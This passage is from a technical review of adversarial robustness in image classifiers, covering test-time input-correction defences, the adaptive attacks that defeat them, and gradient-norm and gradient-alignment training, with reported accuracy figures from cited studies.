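The proof makes strong assumptions. The loss has to be smooth, and if it rises in one direction it has to fall in the opposite one. The layer has to change the same colour value that the attacker has just picked, whereas the real layer changes all of them. The formula compares two query budgets that are each large enough to bring the attacker to a nearly flat part of the loss, but this doesn't prove that the attacker needs that many queries, or that the network gives a wrong answer once the attacker gets there. Finally, the proof assumes that the network's answer is correct to begin with, which is what a successful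 attack changes.

### Why the layer keeps a wrong answer

Suppose a network answers "class 1" if x is positive and "class 2" otherwise, and the layer moves x by 0.3 away from zero. The layer moves a picture of class 1 from x = 0.05 to 0.35. If an attacker first pushes the picture to −0.05, the network answers "class 2", and the layer moves the picture to −0.35, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. The boundary is still at zero, so the same changes fool the network with and without the layer.

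The result is the same with more classes, as long as the two steps raise the top class relative to the others. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that numerical errors rarely change the decision, and don't change it at all when the steps are smaller. They concluded that the layer can't make a network more robust, and that any measured gain must come from masking.

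The layer does change the scores, which many attacks rely on. If the gap between the two logits in the example is 100x, then at x = 0.05 the gap is 5 and the loss is about 0.007. After the correction, the gap is 35 and the loss is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The computer typically rounds a loss this small to zero, as happens with defensive distillation. An attacker who follows the loss then finds it flat almost everywhere, although the boundary is as close as before.

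Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per picture, it reduced the robust CIFAR-10 network to 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Attacked pictures computed on the network without the layer reduced both versions to 63.7%. That figure still overstates the protected network's robustness, because AutoAttack had already reduced the unprotected network to 60.5%, and adding the layer leaves its decisions practically unchanged.

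Alfarra and colleagues had tried two label-only attacks, but on only 100 pictures. Under one of them, the Boundary Attack, accuracy was 86% with or without the layer, close to the 88% on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was set up wrongly or stopped too early.

### Is black-box robustness a reasonable goal?

Alfarra and colleagues pointed out that, in the worst case, an attacker who knows about the layer can attack the original classifier, because a change that fools the classifier also fools the version with the layer. They concluded that the classifier's robustness is a lower bound on the worst-case robustness of the version with the layer. Their argument gives an upper bound instead, since it means that the layer can't make the network more robust in the worst case.

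They defended the layer by arguing that an attacker with full knowledge of the model is the least realistic case, because commercial services tend not to disclose how their models work. Worst-case figures therefore "may be uninteresting for real deployments". They also argued that if two networks do equally well in the worst case, the one that better resists black-box attacks is preferable.

The layer also fails by this standard, which is a sensible way to break a tie, because RayS is a black-box attack. The layer only protects against attackers who rely on the scores and don't switch to a method that uses labels. A service could get much the same protection just by returning labels without scores.

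### Attacking every class at once

To repair a wrong answer, a correction has to be able to move the picture back across the boundary. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tried to do this without knowing the true class. Their Hedge Defense starts from a random point within 8/255 of the picture it receives. It then takes 20 PGD steps that raise the sum of the losses for all the classes, and classifies the result. With C classes, the gradient it follows is

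Σᵢ (C · pᵢ − 1) · ∂zᵢ/∂x

The formula doesn't use the true label. It raises the logits of classes with more than an equal share of the probability and lowers the rest.

Wu and colleagues argued that this favours the true class in adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training makes the loss for the true class change more slowly than the losses for the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that moving a single input to the right raises all the false logits equally and doesn't affect the true one. The gradient above then reduces to 1 − C · p, where p is the probability of the true class. If p is above 1/C, the gradient is negative, so the defence moves the input left, which lowers the false logits and makes the true class more probable.

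With ten classes and enough room to move, this would rescue a picture even if the attack had left the true class with only 11%. With two classes the threshold is a half, so the defence only reinforces the answer the network already gives, just like the anti-adversary layer. (Wu and colleagues illustrate their idea with a two-class model in which the defence does repair wrong answers, but that model follows the raw scores and leaves out the softmax.)

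In their measurements on a CIFAR-10 network, the true class did generally have the gentler slope when Hedge Defense corrected a wrong answer, and the steeper slope when it made a correct answer wrong. The defence didn't help a network without adversarial training, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%.

Wu and colleagues computed the attacked pictures on the network without the defence. They argued that a defence shouldn't interfere with the attack, and that adding the correction during the attack would make it much weaker. But the attacker then doesn't know that a correction is coming. Some attacks stop as soon as the picture crosses the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. For one robust network, accuracy under FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change, was 53.6% with no correction, 69.3% with random noise alone and 74.3% with Hedge Defense. Under PGD,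 which goes further past the boundary, the figures were 55.8%, 56.0% and 59.0%.

Hedge Defense raised one robust network's accuracy under attack from 63.2% to 65.7%, counting a picture as safe only if it survived all nine attacks tested. Its developers also reported that the defence survived attackers who knew about it. According to Croce and colleagues, however, the developers' attack on the full defence ignored the defence's random starting point.

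Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of Hedge Defense because no official code was available. Their attack included five steps of the defence and averaged each gradient over four random starts. They tested the resulting pictures against the full 20-step defence. The network that scored 63.0% without the defence scored 61.0% with it. On two other networks, the defence made almost no difference (59.2% with and without it on one, 45.2% compared with 45.0% on the other).

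### Asking for consistent answers

Another way to do without the true label is to use two altered copies of the picture. A network should give similar outputs for both, and an attack might disturb that agreement. In 2020 Shi, Holtz and Mishne proposed changing the picture until the two outputs agree as closely as possible. As Croce and colleagues describe it, the method lowers the distance

|f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))|

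where a₁ and a₂ are the two alterations. It takes five PGD steps, repeats them for eleven different limits on the size of the correction, and keeps the version with the smallest distance. The classifier also learns this agreement task during training, so that both tasks should come to depend on the same features.

The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.0% against one-step attacks computed without the correction. These attacks often did more damage than the multi-step attack PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defence, including the correction. At each step of the attack, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images the correction produced, aiming to make the whole path lead to a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

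The result makes sense because a network can be consistently wrong. If an attacker finds a picture for which both copies get the same wrong label, the correction has no disagreement between them to reduce.

### Nine defences, and whose gradient they use

These three methods all use the classifier's own gradient. Others use a second model to judge whether the picture looks natural or attacked. Croce and colleagues tested seven methods that correct the picture, with an attack budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running times are per picture, as multiples of the time without the defence.

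| Correction | Gradient it uses | Claimed | Measured | Without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | classifier's own | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | classifier's own | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Label consistency | classifier's own | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Contrastive purification | added network that reads the classifier's layers | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
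| AID-purifier | attack detector that reads the classifier's layers | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Manifold transformation | separate attack detector | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Score-based purification | generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The fourth and fifth methods are mixed cases because the added network works on the classifier's internal activations, so its gradient has to pass back through the classifier's layers to reach the picture.

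The study's other two defences change the network's internal computation instead of the picture, and they did no better. One fell from a claimed 57.8% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without it. The other scored 5.6% at a budget of only 2/255.

All nine papers overestimated the robustness of their defences. Five of the defences started from a network that was already robust; four made it less robust, and the fifth did not improve it. The gains in the second-to-last column are all for networks that had little or no robustness to start with. The largest gain came from score-based purification, which used a generative model to raise a classifier's robustness from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training produces a more robust network that takes a fraction of the compute to run.

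Croce and colleagues used 1,000 pictures for most tests, and the running times depend on the hardware and code. They called the results disappointing but still considered test-time correction promising.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

Interest in the idea has revived with large pre-trained models, which are expensive to retrain. One such model, CLIP, was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. Its vision encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another part does the same for texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can recognize classes it wasn't specifically trained on, but it is as easy to fool as any ordinary classifier.

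Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, correct the picture with the gradient of CLIP's own vision encoder. They don't try to guess the class. Their counterattack looks for a change δ that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is:

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with every entry of δ at most 4/255

The reasoning is that an attack leaves the picture's embedding in a bad place, so moving it almost anywhere else is an improvement. The same move could do harm if the picture is unaltered, so the method first tests how far small random noise shifts the embedding. Xing and colleagues had noticed that this shift is smaller for attacked pictures than for clean ones. If the shift is at least 20% of the embedding's length, the method adds only the noise. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps and averages the stages, with about 87% of the weight on the last.

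Wu and colleagues reported the opposite, that attacked pictures are unusually sensitive to noise. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues studied adversarially trained networks, or because of attacks that stop close to the boundary.

Here are average accuracies over 16 data sets under ten steps of PGD, with an attack budget of 1/255:

| Method | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.5% | 2.7% |
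| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4% | 12.0% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% |
| Nine flipped and cropped copies | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| Counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| Best adversarial fine-tuning | 42.3% | 28.8% |

The counterattack did best, and random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, so the gradient matters. But combining the answers for nine flipped and cropped copies came within six points of the counterattack on average without a gradient, although its results varied a lot between runs. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures was also uneven. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%.

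At an attack budget of 4/255, CLIP scored 0.1% alone and 20.6% with the counterattack, which used five steps instead of two. For models already adversarially fine-tuned, the counterattack added only 2 to 3 points at 1/255 with two of the fine-tuning methods and 14 points with a third.

These tests assumed that the attacker had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. The reported gains for Hedge Defense came from a similar test and disappeared when the attacker took the correction into account. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can defeat defences of this type, and discuss how one might break theirs. The 39.2% is for an attacker who doesn't expect a correction, so it can't be compared with a figure from RobustBench.

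### What the defender gains by moving last

A correction at test time gives the defender an advantage if the attacker doesn't expect it, because the attacker has to commit to a picture before the defender responds. But the correction is a fixed procedure T, and a classifier f that applies it first is just another function of the picture, f(T(x)). An attacker with a copy of both f and T can test pictures before submitting one, and choose a picture that is still misclassified after the correction.

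If the correction shifts all pictures in a small neighbourhood by roughly the same amount, the attacker can cancel it by subtracting that shift in advance, as far as the budget allows. In other cases the attacker can make the correction help the attack. In the extreme case for Hedge Defense, the attacker has to push the true class's probability below 1/C, and the defence then lowers it further. That takes a larger change than crossing the decision boundary, so a correction could in principle make a network more robust. But it would have to leave no picture within the budget that fools the network, which is the same requirement a network without a correction has to meet.

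Random choices don't solve this, because the attacker can average over several draws. Contrastive purification scored 58.4% under such an attack and 56.4% when Croce and colleagues fixed its random choices, so the randomness added about two percentage points.

A defender might also try to make attacks require too much computation, a possibility that Croce and colleagues raise for future designs. Hedge Defense shows how hard that is, because it increased the defender's work more than the attacker's. It needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes per picture, where an ordinary network needs one forward pass, so the defender does about 41 times as much work. The attack that defeated it ran five defence steps and one final pass for each of four random starts. Each attack step therefore took 24 forward and backward passes instead of one, or about 24 times as much work. The defender also has to do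 the extra work for every picture, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

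## Does controlling the input gradient in training make a network robust?

Gradient-norm training changes the classifier itself, whereas a correction at test time leaves the classifier's input gradients as large as before. The developer adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so the network learns both to classify pictures correctly and to react weakly to small changes in them. After training, it classifies a picture in one ordinary forward pass, without computing a gradient. The method is therefore a direct test of the steepness claim, that networks are vulnerable because their input gradients are large.

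### Differentiating a gradient

When the attacker may change every colour value by up to ε, the usual objective is

L(x) + λ · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To lower this by adjusting the weights, the software has to differentiate an expression that already contains a derivative. The standard method is double backpropagation:

1. Run the picture forwards and compute the loss.
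2. Backpropagate to the picture, which gives the input gradient.
3. Add up the absolute values of its entries, multiply by λ and add the result to the loss.
4. Backpropagate from this total to the weights, through the calculations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.

Step 4 is expensive in large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced it with a measurement. They compute the direction d of the gradient, take a small step h along it, and penalise the squared slope

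((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

They treat d as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster. The measurement also depends partly on the loss's curvature, because a loss that bends upwards within the step gives a larger value.

### Why a small gradient limits the damage

If the loss were a straight-line function of the picture, no change within the budget could raise it by more than

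ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where g is the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method reaches this maximum, so the penalty is an estimate of the damage the attacker can do. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, the Euclidean length of the gradient would take the place of the sum.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same approximation to connect the penalty with adversarial training. When ε is small, training on the average of the loss before and after a one-step attack amounts to minimising L + (ε/2) · Σ|gᵢ|. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD, and all the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But their test attacks changed each value by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

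The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. Finlay and Oberman accounted for this with a remainder term. Let M be the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct one, so that the network is right when M is negative. A picture is safe if

−M(x) > ε · Σᵢ |∂M/∂xᵢ| + ω(ε)

Here ω(ε) is the most by which M can rise above its straight-line estimate within the budget. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6 and the summed gradient is 10. With a budget of 8/255, the gradient term is about 0.31, so the picture is safe if ω is below 0.29. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, and the resulting bound was wrong on some test pictures.

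In a ReLU network, the remainder can be large even where the gradient is zero. Let M(x) = −0.2 + ReLU(50 · (x − 0.01)), with the picture at x = 0. The ReLU is off there, so the gradient is zero, but at x = 0.03 the ReLU is on and M is 0.8. The network therefore makes a mistake within the usual budget, and penalizing the gradient at x = 0 does not prevent it.

With the cross-entropy loss, training can also shrink the input gradient without making the model more robust, by scaling up the weights. In logistic regression, the summed gradient for a picture of class 1 is (1 − p) · Σ|wᵢ|. If the picture has a score of 2 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 100, the summed gradient is 11.9, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by 3.1, which is enough to change the answer. Multiplying all the weights and the offset by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, and the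 same changes to the picture still fool it. But the summed gradient drops to 0.000002, because the model is now almost certain of its answer.

### Why researchers thought the method was weak

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data. Ororbia and colleagues later rediscovered the formula as a defence against attacks and called it DataGrad, but they implemented only an approximation, according to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017).

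Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the exact version on small convolutional networks that classified images of digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted one-step attacks computed on other networks. When the perturbations were large, they often did so better than networks given one-step adversarial training. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. Training took slightly more than twice as long as usual.

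Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed attacked pictures to 11 people. When an attack had made an ordinary network misread a handwritten digit, people agreed with the attacker's class 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the penalised network. The study is tiny, but it suggests that the attacker sometimes had to change what the picture showed to fool the penalised network.

A stronger test came from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*. They compared the usual penalty with one on the gradient of the logit gap, meaning the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. These are accuracies for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network when the attacker may change each value by 3, apparently in brightness steps:

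| Training | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on the cross-entropy gradient | 19.1% | 2.6% |
| Penalty on the logit-gap gradient | 53.7% | 50.1% |

The confidence shortcut may explain the second row. If the loss gradient is small only because p is close to 1, the first few steps of the attack lower p and the gradient grows again. The same shortcut doesn't work for the gradient of the logit gap, because multiplying the logits by 10 makes that gradient ten times as large. But even this network fell to 17% at a budget of 9.

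Finlay and Oberman got better results with a stronger network, which they tested against several kinds of attack, including one that doesn't use gradients. Their best network correctly classified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255, and 91.0% of unaltered ones. A network adversarially trained for that budget scored 54.0% and 83.7%, so the gap on attacked pictures was nearly 13 points. Finlay and Oberman called their method competitive and reported a gap of about 5 points, but they were comparing it with a network adversarially trained for a budget of only 2/255. Their method took less than half as long as adversarial training.

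A more general objection is that a gradient penalty only constrains the network very close to the training pictures. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) cites this argument, and *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) makes the same point about combining two such penalties. Finlay and Oberman also noted that researchers had become sceptical of the whole idea because several earlier defences that aimed for small gradients had turned out to mask them.

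### The 2024 result on ImageNet

The best evidence in favour of the method comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used a Swin transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and repeatedly combines information from neighbouring patches. They started from a network that others had already trained on ordinary pictures, then trained it for 100 more epochs on ImageNet with the objective

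0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the network's input scale. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the loss after a full-budget attack. Training used only unattacked pictures. The comparison network was adversarially trained with three PGD steps, also starting from an already trained network.

These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

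| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-norm | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Against perturbations of up to 4/255, training with the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. It took 1.85 seconds per batch, about 63% as long as adversarial training (2.94 seconds), while ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to about 76%.

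The gap to adversarial training grew from 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, as expected from a method based on a first-order approximation. Adversarial training might have done better at the smaller budgets if it had been aimed at them. Against a 100-step PGD attack, the gap stayed below 10 points at every budget up to 32/255.

Several results suggest that gradient masking doesn't explain the robustness, a concern because the training directly shrinks the input gradient that most attacks follow. AutoAttack doesn't rely on the cross-entropy gradient alone, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. A transfer attack from the adversarially trained network left 63.6% accuracy, while PGD on the penalised network itself left about 54%, so attacking with the network's own gradients was more effective. Accuracy also fell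 smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. Finally, the finished network is a standard Swin transformer, without the added blocks or random choices that have made AutoAttack unreliable on other defences.

The training recipe may have prevented the network from shrinking its gradient just by becoming more confident. It softens the labels, so the target for the correct class is somewhat below 1. If the penalty uses the same labels, a nearly certain prediction leaves a gap between p and the target, and larger logits then increase the gradient.

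The 51.6% is still above the 46.69% ImageNet average of the RobustBench models in Bunzel's 2026 survey. Adversarial training has done better, reaching 59.6% with a larger Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method looks much weaker. An 18-layer ResNet reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was higher with the penalty (77.7% compared with 69.8%). Both robust accuracies are far below the 53.44% average and the 75.28% maximum in Bunzel's survey. Part of that gap comes from the network's small size, so these results don't show how robust the penalty could make a larger network.

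### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier results to the activation function. They took a trained ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and made copies with GELU and SiLU, which look like ReLU with a rounded corner. After brief fine-tuning, they trained all the copies with the same recipe for 50 epochs. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet using AutoAttack at 4/255.

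| Training | Activation | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-norm | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient-norm | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation made a difference of more than 23 points for the penalty and of one or two for adversarial training.

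A network with a single hidden unit shows what goes wrong. Let its output be v · a(wx), where a is the activation function. The input gradient is g = v · w · a′(wx), and to reduce it, training needs to know how it depends on the weight w:

∂g/∂w = v · a′(wx) + v · w · x · a″(wx)

The first term comes from the weight's direct effect on the slope. The second comes from the weight's effect on the unit's operating point, since the slope may be different at the new point. For ReLU, a″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the second term vanishes. Training can then shrink the slopes of the units that are on, but its signal doesn't account for the jumps in the input gradient that may occur when a change in the weights switches units on or off.

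The ReLU network's accuracy of 16.9% on unaltered pictures suggests that its training failed, so this result isn't evidence that a ReLU network with small gradients would be fragile. ReLU doesn't always cause this failure. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks successfully on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their finite step could cross the borders between linear regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed at the necessary penalty strength without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, so earlier studies may have failed for that reason too.

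### Small gradients that don't stay small

Adversarial training also produces small gradients, although it doesn't penalise them explicitly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average summed gradient of publicly available ImageNet networks on 10,000 pictures:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 35.0% |
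| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 59.6% |

For Swin-B the ratio is about 104, so to a first approximation the same small attack raises the robust network's loss by about a hundredth as much. In the robust network, the average gradient was 11 on pictures where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. This comparison is weaker evidence that steepness matters, because a confident correct answer tends to have both a small loss gradient and a big lead over the other classes, and the lead could explain why the attack failed.

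The size of the gradient at the original picture doesn't fully explain robustness. The Swin transformer trained with a gradient-norm penalty and the adversarially trained one had the same average Euclidean gradient length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. But the network trained with the penalty kept 51.6% accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained one kept 56.1%. Along the path from the original picture to an attacked version, the gradient grew in both networks, but faster in the one trained with the penalty. For random changes within the budget, that network's loss also departed about one and a half times as far from a straight line as the other's. Adversarial training uses those nearby points, while the penalty applies only at the original picture.

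This partly confirms the old objection that a gradient penalty constrains the network only near the training pictures. But on a smooth network, the penalty's effect evidently extends far enough to protect most of the pictures that adversarial training protects.

*DREG* (2026) identifies a different weakness, inside the network. The input gradient is the product of the derivatives of all the layers, so it can be small even if one layer amplifies its input by 100, as long as another shrinks its input to a hundredth. *DREG* penalises the layers' derivatives separately, which consistently did better than an input-gradient penalty in its experiments. But it presents the method as a general-purpose penalty, so the comparison may be only indirect evidence about resistance to attacks.

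### Copying a robust network's gradients

When displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient traces the outlines of the object in the image. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to have gradients that trace these outlines.

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, copied the pattern from a robust network, the teacher. In their most convincing experiment, the teacher had gone through adversarial training on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They replaced its last layer and trained the new one on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. They then trained a second network, the student, to classify the same pictures, to keep its input gradients close to the teacher's, and to prevent a third network, the discriminator, from telling the two sets of gradients apart.

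| Network | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Teacher with new last layer | 77.2% | 22.5% |
| Student | 88.7% | 43.0% |
| PGD-based training | 87.3% | 45.3% |

The student had never been given an attacked picture, yet it came within 2.3 points of adversarial training and was much more robust than its teacher.

Other variants lose more accuracy as the attack takes more steps. A student whose teacher was trained only on handwritten digits scored 63.6% under 5 steps of PGD, 56.9% under 10 and 43.5% under 20. Its accuracy was still falling quickly at 20 steps, so its true accuracy under attack is probably below 43.5%. Another variant fell from 58.8% under 5 steps to 18.7% under 100. The best student lost only half a percentage point between 50 and 100 steps, but these experiments predate AutoAttack.

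Copying a robust teacher's gradients also can't separate the effect of their pattern from the effect of their size. The teacher's gradients are small, so a student that matches them has small gradients too, and the steepness claim would predict the same result.

### Does the pattern cause robustness?

For a linear classifier with two classes and a score w·x, the gradient is w, and the distance from a picture x to the boundary is exactly |w·x| / |w|, the length of the picture's projection onto the gradient. The boundary is therefore further away when the gradient points more closely along the picture.

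For deep networks, Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that gives only an upper limit on an approximate measure of robustness. The limit is this projection plus a term that shrinks as the gradient grows. A network with large, badly aligned gradients therefore can't be very robust by this measure, but good alignment doesn't guarantee robustness.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the gradient's pattern from that of its size. They trained a Swin transformer to increase the cosine similarity between the gradient of a likely class's logit and a map of the picture's edges, a measure that doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. The network's accuracy was 76.8% on unaltered pictures and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the figure for adversarial training. The researchers consider this significant evidence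 that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

It is certainly more than an ordinary network achieves, but the gradient may still have shrunk as a side effect. A network that responds to broad outlines instead of fine noise could well have a smaller gradient. To tell whether the gradient's pattern or its size explains the result, one would have to change the pattern while holding the size fixed, or compare networks with equally large gradients.

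Other results from the same study suggest that concentrating the gradient on edges isn't enough to make a network robust. When the reward ignored the signs of the gradient entries, the network learned to concentrate its gradient on the edges, but the gradient's sign flipped from pixel to pixel and the network didn't become robust. The version that worked was 21 points less robust than the adversarially trained network, even though its gradient strength matched the edges more closely (a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.56).

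How much alignment helps also depends on the data and on what the gradients are aligned with. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues aligned gradients with images representative of each class, which improved robustness on small data sets but only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

### A flat network that never reads its gradient

In the ImageNet experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues deliberately changed the gradient's size, and robust accuracy rose from 0% to 51.6%. This supports the steepness claim better than a correlation could, although the penalty may also have changed other things, such as which features the network uses. The penalty gives the finished network no information about its own gradient, so a network can be at least this robust without the information described in the missing-information claim.

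The weaker claim, that the gradient helps only during training, still holds. But in gradient-norm training, the optimiser uses the gradient to find which weights make the network's output change sharply with its input, and the network doesn't learn to interpret the gradient itself.

Even in training, the input gradient may not be essential. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises a network's sensitivity along a small set of directions, which it recomputes at every training step without differentiating with respect to the input. In an experiment with 784 inputs, seven such directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial changes, while seven random directions accounted for almost none. The training took about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. The penalty still controls steepness but measures it in another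 way. Multi-step adversarial training remained substantially better at large budgets.
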